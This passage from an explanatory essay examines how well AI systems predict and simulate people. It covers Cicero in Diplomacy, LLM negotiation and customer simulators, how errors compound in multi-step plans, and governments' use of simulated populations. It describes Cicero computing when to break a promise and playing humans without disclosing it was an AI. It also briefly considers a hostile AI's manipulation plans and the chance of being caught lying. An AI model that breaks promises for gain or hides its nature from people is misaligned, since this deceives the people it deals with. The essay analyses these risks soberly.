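| λ | Predicted chance that the ally breaks the promise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.02 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 94% |

In a real game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do, so Cicero repeated the calculation for everyone and averaged the results as it went. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), which introduced the method, tested it on Diplomacy without messages. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher.

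Cicero used a smaller λ to choose its own moves than to predict its opponents' moves, so its choices depended mostly on the payoff, while its predictions stayed closer to how people usually play. It chose the action with the highest value of u(a) + λ × ln τ(a), where λ was 0.003. If the payoffs in the example were on Cicero's scale, keeping the promise would score 0.1997 and breaking it would score 0.2431, so Cicero would break it.

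The conversation changed these predictions. In one position, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and moved its own forces away. When England replied angrily, Cicero predicted an attack about 90% of the time and attacked first. When England demanded that it leave two territories undefended, Cicero refused, because agreeing would have made it too vulnerable. Cicero estimated whether the other player would gain by breaking their word, and didn't try to detect lies as such.

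Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling the other players it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Its messages were largely honest because they had to fit the moves it was planning at the time, so it didn't need to lie systematically to do well.

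This is strong evidence that a system that plans with a model of people can beat them, at least in a game with fixed rules, known payoffs and a huge archive of human play. It is weaker evidence about longer relationships, because Cicero considered how its messages would affect the current turn but not how they might affect another player's trust later on. Each round of negotiation also lasted only five minutes, which may have kept players from noticing Cicero's mistakes.

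### Newer contests with people

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared 13 of them and found that larger ones did better. But *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that models and people can negotiate quite differently, so playing well against other models is weak evidence that a model would play well against people.

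In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025. The study measured how each pair divided the *surplus*, the amount by which a deal improved on walking away. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In a job negotiation with several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, GPT-5 took 46.2% and the students took 53.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

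The property result may overstate GPT-5's skill, because it was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. The result also doesn't show that GPT-5's advantage came from predicting the students. For some of the students, the researchers added instructions that made GPT-5 keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round, but these instructions didn't significantly increase its share.

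A model can know what someone wants and still fail to profit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated the sale of a car, including its price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one side was given a ranked list of what the other cared about. The informed models described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but often failed to use them. When only the seller had the list, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one, because the seller gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return.

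Requiring the models to name a concession and a demand before every offer didn't make the final deals more efficient. The two models tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were already old in late 2026. Their developers trained them as helpful assistants, which may be why they were so accommodating. An AI with aims opposed to ours might bargain harder, so these results are only mildly reassuring.

In a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors, models did win by predicting their opponents' moves. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited but can't expect to win either, so winning consistently requires finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had earlier played against 15 simple programs, each with a pattern to discover. The models played the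 same programs for 300 rounds at a time. The leading models won more often than people did and beat more complicated opponents.

Wang and colleagues then searched for short computer programs that reproduced each player's choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the best program for people. This fits the idea that the model won by predicting better, though a program can reproduce choices without working the way the player does. The opponents also followed fixed rules, which people rarely do once they notice they are losing.

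People also behave differently when they think they are dealing with an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labeled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. When players labeled as human faced one opponent with each label, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their first proposals. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

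An AI planner that learned from how people treat each other would overestimate how well they would treat it. Cicero avoided this problem by playing anonymously. A system that people know is an AI would need data on how they respond to AI. Chatbot companies are collecting large amounts of this data.

### Rehearsing a conversation with simulated people

An AI could practice on simulated people before a real conversation. Companies already test customer-service agents in a similar way, with one language model playing the customer and another the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked this method by having people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers instead. These participants all dealt with the same agent, GPT-4o, and followed instructions for 18 shopping tasks, such as returning part of an order.

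The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the agent succeeded in 50% of simulated conversations on average. With American customers it succeeded in 45.2%. These averages are close because the errors on different tasks partly canceled out.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest in simulation | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderately easy in simulation | 60% | 39.0% |

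Across all six levels of difficulty, the average gap was 15.1 points. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only five times in simulation, and a task that fails five times may succeed on the sixth try. The gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American English.

Simulated customers were polite in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real customers, and asked questions about twice as often. They also made fewer mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones, and found that the customer alone was to blame in 62% of the real conversations and 40% of the simulated ones.

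Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found the same in a larger test with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 tasks. The agent, this time GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Real customers left things out, wrote short messages and complained when something went wrong. Simulated customers tended to give every detail at the start and politely try another approach after an error. On a 0-to-100 scale of overall resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

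Models that were stronger in general weren't reliably better at playing customers. Telling one model about the known differences made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

An AI system planning against people would most need to foresee when someone will misunderstand, lose patience or refuse, but simulated people do all three less often than real people do. A plan that worked in simulation could easily fail in reality. However, the tests cover customers who wanted the agent to succeed, so the errors could be larger or smaller with people who are suspicious of the AI.

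### How errors accumulate, and how a planner can recover

Even fairly reliable predictions make a long plan fragile. Suppose a plan works only if five predictions come true, each is 80% reliable, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The plan will fail two times out of three. For a 90% chance of success, each prediction would have to be about 98% reliable.

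Prediction errors are seldom independent. If all five predictions depend on whether one person trusts the AI, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the plan's chance of success could be as high as 80%. But later predictions are often harder, because people adapt to what has already happened. If the five predictions are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% reliable in turn, the plan has only a 15% chance of success.

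This calculation assumes that the planner decides everything in advance, but it could instead revise its plan as it sees what happens. Cicero recalculated its plans every time it sent or received a message, so a wrong guess about one reply didn't have to ruin the rest of the game. The table shows how much a second attempt at each step would help in the example with five 80% predictions.

| What happens after a failed step | Chance that all five steps succeed |
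|---|---|
| The plan ends | 33% |
| A second attempt works 40% of the time | 53% |
| A second attempt works 80% of the time | 82% |

Answers to offers also provide information. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which three players trade colored chips without knowing what the chips are worth to each other. A player might value a blue chip at anything from $0.10 to $1.00. If she refuses to sell one for $0.50, it is presumably worth more than that to her. If she then accepts $0.75, her value is probably between $0.50 and $0.75.

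A conventional program that reasoned this way achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible gains from trade. In the version of the game with three kinds of chips, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of language models 62%. However, people, language models and copies of the program each traded only among themselves. The program assumed that others accept any trade that benefits them, which was true of its copies. People sometimes reject a profitable offer because it seems unfair, and the program would then misjudge what their chips are worth.

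Revising a plan helps only if the planner notices the error while there is still time to correct it. A customer who misunderstands a question will usually answer a clearer one, but someone who catches an AI system in a lie may stop listening, tell others or have it shut down, and predicting their next reply more accurately won't help then. The plans that Bostrom feared probably include steps like this, where the effects of a single wrong prediction can't be undone.

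People can observe and revise too. Cicero's opponents had little chance to, because they had five minutes a turn and didn't know they were playing an AI. GPT-5's negotiations with students were also short, lasting at most six rounds. Over months, people can compare experiences, check what an AI system has told them and change the rules it works under. None of these experiments measured how well a model predicts people who have that much time to respond.

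## Can simulated populations improve policy?

Governments also need to predict how people will react. Unlike a manipulator or a hostile AI system, they can check their predictions by running trials openly, asking people what they think and publishing the results. Simulation is therefore best justified when it helps a government decide what to test or ask.

### Choosing what to test

Trials are expensive, so an agency can test only a few of its ideas. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, interviewed Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers who had GPT-4 simulate hundreds of survey treatments. Hewitt said that before testing a way to raise trust in vaccines, he would "definitely first simulate that experiment" and use the result to supplement his intuition. He thinks trust in the model matters less for this use, because researchers still judge what works by real people's answers.

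As with propaganda, even weak predictions improve the choice. Suppose a tax office has 20 draft letters and can afford to test five. If it picks five at random, there is a 25% chance that the best letter is among them. If it picks the five with the largest predicted effects, and predicted and true effects have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 60%. At a correlation of 0.2, it is still nearly 40%. (Both figures assume that the effects follow a bell curve.)

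An office that tests only the letters the model ranks highest will never find out whether any of the letters it ranked low were good. It could find out by adding one or two of the low-ranked letters, chosen at random, to each trial. No government seems to have published such a check. The evidence for screening comes from researchers who compared predictions with the results of completed studies, including Vivalt's forecasts of economics trials.

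### Trying out public messages

In January 2021, the British government published a poster urging people to stay at home. It showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The government withdrew it within days. In September 2026, GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, published *Before It Goes Public*, which gives the poster as an example of what the agency's app Echo is meant to prevent.

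An official pastes a draft announcement into Echo, and AI personas describe how they might react. GovTech built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups, so their opinions come from what Singaporeans said. In one demonstration, the draft announced $2 billion to help employers raise low wages over three years. A persona of a small-business owner complained about costs and regulation. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would be different once the money ran out. Better wording might satisfy the business owner, but the intellectual's question is about the policy itself.

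These are sensible questions, but the demonstration doesn't show that officials would have missed them or that the public would ask them. Employers had raised the business owner's concerns in earlier focus groups. GovTech describes the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and says it aims to make focus groups sharper, not to hold fewer of them. It could test Echo by recording the predicted objections before a real announcement and counting how many of the later complaints Echo had predicted.

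*A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing, with mixed lessons* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a commercial test that measured real customers' behavior. In a study of about 330,000 customers, a bank compared its usual messages with offers personalized with the help of digital twins. The new process got higher response rates for two kinds of financial offers. But the comparison doesn't show how much the twins contributed, because the bank had no third group whose offers came from the same process without them.

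Central banks have a particular interest in testing messages, because what they say about inflation can affect prices and wages. So far they have mostly done research:

- **Indonesia.** Utama, Andina and Oktavia, in *Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*, used GPT-4 to simulate 5,400 households and examined how different information changed their expectations for the coming year. Whether real households react in the same way is a question for an experiment on real households.
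- **Britain.** Anesti and colleagues took advantage of the fact that GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before British inflation surged. The Bank of England's household survey therefore gave them answers that the model couldn't have memorized. Like real people, the model was especially sensitive to food prices, but it had no consistent model of inflation. The Bank published the study in June 2026 as research in progress, not as a tool for setting policy.
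- **The euro area.** In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), simulated traders read transcripts of the European Central Bank's press conferences and forecast interest rates. The researchers compared disagreement among these traders with disagreement in the real market. They propose that a central bank could run a statement through the simulation before releasing it, to see whether it is likely to unsettle markets.

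The last proposal depends on simulated people disagreeing when real ones do. At a European Central Bank conference in March 2026, Goldfayn Frank (2026) commented on a paper that counted the lower variance of simulated answers as an advantage. Goldfayn Frank objected that disagreement about inflation is informative, because it affects how people form expectations and how monetary policy works. Simulated answers that vary too little would lose this information. A simulation that always understated disagreement could still be useful if its disagreement rose and fell when real disagreement did.

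### Estimating what would have happened anyway

To judge a job training program, a government needs to know what the participants would have earned without it. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, successfully estimated this for American programs. Each of their "digital twins" uses tax records to predict one person's earnings but, unlike a language model, can't answer questions.

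The method has three main steps:

1. A machine-learning model studies people who did not take the training. It learns to predict their later earnings from their work history, industry, demographics and neighborhood.
2. The model predicts what each participant would have earned without the program.
3. The researchers subtract this prediction from the participant's real earnings, with a correction for how likely different kinds of people were to enroll.

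They had records of 105,216 participants and tax data on 327 million adults. They compared their estimates with 37 randomized trials of 24 programs, carried out between 2000 and 2019. The estimates' typical error was about as large as the trials' own and 60% smaller than that of the statistical methods used in earlier work.

People who sign up for training may be more motivated than those who don't, and tax records don't measure motivation. Chetty and colleagues accept that this may bias their estimates. They use the 37 trials to measure how large the errors tend to be, and then apply that uncertainty to untested programs. Suppose past errors average zero and have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the estimated gain for a new program is $3,000 a year, the true gain is probably between $1,000 and $5,000.

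Companies that sell simulated people could also publish their errors across many trials, but they can't cite Chetty's results as evidence for their own products. A minister who hears that digital twins match randomized trials should ask which kind of twin was tested. Chetty's kind works only after people have taken part in a program, so it can't predict the effect of a program that hasn't started. Chetty leads an organization that uses the method to invest in training programs.

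### Simulating a whole society

The most ambitious simulations let thousands of simulated people, or *agents*, influence one another. In principle, a government could use one to see how a policy would change what people say to their neighbors and what the neighbors then do.

In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) built a simulated society of 100 agents to study vaccine hesitancy, which means delaying or refusing vaccination. The agents' demographic traits were drawn from a large American survey. In each simulated week, the agents read invented news, a description of the government's policy and one another's posts, then wrote a post and rated their willingness to be vaccinated from 1 to 4. The researchers tried weak and strong versions of payments ($10 and $50), community ambassadors and mandates.

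They first adjusted the agents to match the real level of hesitancy at the start, which was 45%. Each agent gave a probability for each of the four ratings, and the researchers made these probabilities more or less even:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

Suppose an agent gives the four ratings probabilities of 10%, 10%, 35% and 45%. The two lowest ratings count as hesitant, so the agent has a 20% chance of being hesitant. Setting T = 2 raises that chance to 33%, and as T grows, it approaches 50% regardless of the agent's original probabilities. Agents that answered at random would miss the real starting level of hesitancy by only five points, so a good match is weak evidence. Even so, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 were more than 20 points off after the adjustment.

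Three other models, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and Phi, failed a basic check because they gave results in the wrong direction for some policies. In the models that passed, the results for strong and weak policies differed by at least 2 points. With only five runs of 100 agents each, a gap of about that size could arise by chance.

The best simulation, which used a small Llama model, tracked real hesitancy over 35 weeks with an average error of 2.82 points. But the researchers selected it by comparing several simulations with the real data, which dated from 2021 and early 2022. Each simulation also included only one policy, whereas real governments used several at once. So the result is a fit to past data, and nobody has shown that the system can forecast.

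Hou and colleagues also asked 18 researchers to rank the six policies. The Llama simulation agreed with their combined ranking on 13 of the 15 possible pairs, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three of the 15 pairs were easy because they compared strong and weak versions of the same policy. Experts can be wrong, so field trials such as the Swedish one would be a better test. Hou and colleagues say their simulation is not meant as definitive policy guidance.

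Other systems are much larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), AgentSociety has more than 10,000 agents, and its developers have used it to study polarization, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and hurricanes. Another system, OASIS, supports up to a million agents. Having more agents doesn't make these systems accurate, for the same reason that adding personas barely improves a simulated poll. Matching the results of an old basic-income trial or the effects of a past hurricane would also be weak evidence of accuracy, because the model may have been trained on accounts of them.

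Some findings from simulated societies may depend more on the shape of the network than on the agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a misinformation simulation in which posting accuracy scores and blocking certain influencers worked well, while encouraging comments did not significantly help. Both successful measures worked best in networks where a few accounts have very many connections. Blocking those accounts would slow the spread of almost anything, which researchers can show with much simpler agents. A language model would be more useful for predicting how people react to an accuracy score, because the network's shape doesn't determine that.

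### When is a forecast enough?

A government can choose a policy from a forecast alone if no plausible error in the forecast would change the choice. Otherwise, a trial may be worth its cost.

Suppose a health service is considering three letters that encourage vaccination. Each would go to a million people at $2 per person, and the service values an additional vaccination at $100. Raising the vaccination rate by one percentage point is worth $1 million (10,000 × $100), so a letter has to raise it by 2 points to pay for itself.

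| Letter | Plausible effect, in points | Net benefit, in $ million | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 9 | 1 to 7 | Send it |
| B | −1 to 1 | −3 to −1 | Drop it |
| C | 0 to 6 | −2 to 4 | Consider a trial |

For letter C, suppose that effects of 0, 3 and 6 points are equally likely. Sending it without a trial has an average net benefit of $1 million, because the possible results are −$2 million, $1 million and $4 million. A trial that revealed the true effect would let the service cancel the letter if the effect were 0, which raises the average to $1.67 million ((0 + 1 + 4) / 3). The trial is therefore worth up to about $670,000. It would be worth running if it cost $200,000, but if it cost $1 million, the service should send the letter without a trial, even though the forecast is uncertain.

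An imperfect trial can still be worth this. If about half of people get vaccinated, a trial with 10,000 people in each group has a standard error of 0.7 points, which is usually small enough to tell these three effects apart. A service that has already decided to send a letter everywhere can often run a trial at almost no extra cost by choosing at random which districts receive the letter first.

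The rule works only if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty in the forecasts, so they should come from the model's past errors on similar interventions. Li and Ji warn that realistic answers from simulated people don't show that the predicted effects are right. If the forecast for letter A came from a simulation that predicts effects twice their real size, as GPT-4's did, the corrected range would be 1.5 to 4.5 points. The letter might then lose money, so the service should consider a trial.

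The range should be wider when the stakes are higher. Even an accurate 80% range misses one result in five. A health service can accept that risk for a letter, but it shouldn't for a reform that would take years to undo.

### Errors within groups and over time

The calculation for the letters covers only the total effect. Suppose a letter raises vaccination by 4 points among 90% of people but lowers it by 5 points among the remaining 10%, who distrust the authorities. The overall effect is 3.1 points, so the letter passes. A simulation that predicted 3.1 points for everybody would match the overall effect exactly, but it would not show the harm to the 10%, who may already be the least protected.

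Models tend to be less accurate for poorer, less educated and minority respondents, many of whom depend heavily on public services. A government should therefore apply the rule separately to each group that a policy could hurt, using errors measured in that group. Nobody has measured these errors for many small groups, so the plausible range for those groups is very wide. Personas built from focus groups, like Echo's, have a related weakness because they draw only on people who attended.

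People may also change their behavior once a policy is in force. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their expectations. For example, paying people to get vaccinated might work well the first time but lead them to wait for the next payment. Text written before a policy existed contains little evidence of how people will adjust to it.

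Trials have this problem too. Paying a few thousand people can't show what happens when everyone expects to be paid. This is a good argument for simulating whole societies, because the simulated agents can react to one another over time. But researchers have tested this kind of simulation least. For now, a government would learn more by introducing a policy in stages and watching how people adapt.

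### Asking a model instead of the public

Even a perfect simulation of public opinion wouldn't replace public consultation, which informs officials but also gives people some power over decisions that affect them. Real residents can reject the question, raise something officials hadn't considered, or organize their neighbors against the plan. Simulated residents may raise the same concerns, but officials can ignore them without anyone complaining.

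Reusing personas also raises a question of consent. GovTech notes that focus-group findings often stay with the team that commissioned them, and that other agencies find them hard to reuse. Personas make reuse easy, but someone who agreed to discuss one policy for an afternoon has not necessarily agreed to let a persona represent them on every later one.

The best reply to all these objections is that governments often act without evidence. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programs in the United States have been tested in a randomized trial, according to Chetty and colleagues. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching four men in Downing Street spend a night making policy over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning.

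Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of the British probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. In 2014, without running a pilot, the Ministry of Justice handed much of this work to private companies and tied their pay to reoffending. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and officials couldn't attribute it to any one company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

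A cheap simulation probably wouldn't have made this process worse, but it might not have made it better. Probation staff objected to the reform, and in Gilbert's view anyone working in the field could have explained why it would fail. The ministry went ahead even though this knowledge was available, and simulated probation officers would have been even easier to ignore than real ones.

Simulation might have helped more in Gilbert's other example. In 2022, the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents" because it said such language damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no poll that asked the public about it. A quick simulation might have prompted someone to wonder whether people cared, but an ordinary poll question might have done the same. A search of the research on how labels affect offenders would have been more useful than either.

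The argument that weak evidence is better than none holds when nobody would otherwise have collected any evidence, but not when officials use a simulation to avoid asking real people they would otherwise have asked. Weak evidence also helps only if officials treat it as weak. An official with a precise but wrong percentage may be less cautious than one who knows there is no evidence.

### For and against the method

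Anthis and colleagues make the most developed case for simulation. They also identify five problems with it: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy, "alienness" and poor generalization. The last three matter especially for policy.

- **Sycophancy** could make simulated citizens too agreeable. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people in economic games and, unlike people, became more so when told "you need to trust the other player". A ministry that tested its own proposal on such citizens would hear too little opposition.
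- **Alienness** means that a model produces humanlike answers by a process unlike human thinking. Its answers may then stop resembling people's when circumstances change, and from the outside there may be no warning.
- **Generalization** is the ability to stay accurate in new situations. Most tests use familiar surveys and well-studied populations, whereas a new policy is often interesting because nobody has tried it.

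Anthis and colleagues believe researchers can solve all five problems. They recommend asking models for direct forecasts, giving them richer information about people, training them on social science data and testing each new generation. They hope simulations will eventually help governments pilot large policy changes. For now, they support using simulations cautiously in pilot and exploratory studies.

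The Pew Research Center has decided not to use AI to "create or model synthetic public opinion", writes Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. It does use AI to write code and sort written answers into categories. Two days after Deane's post, Pew published Smith's critical test of digital twins.

Pew disagrees with Anthis and colleagues less than it seems, because they use the answers differently. Other people quote Pew's percentages as facts about the public, so a simulated figure among them would damage trust in the rest. Anthis and colleagues mostly want ideas that a later study will check. A government could follow both by using simulations to improve drafts and choose which trials to run, while keeping them out of official statistics and reports on public consultations. It would also have to label simulated results wherever they appear, because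 readers of a briefing can't otherwise tell whether a percentage came from people or from a model.
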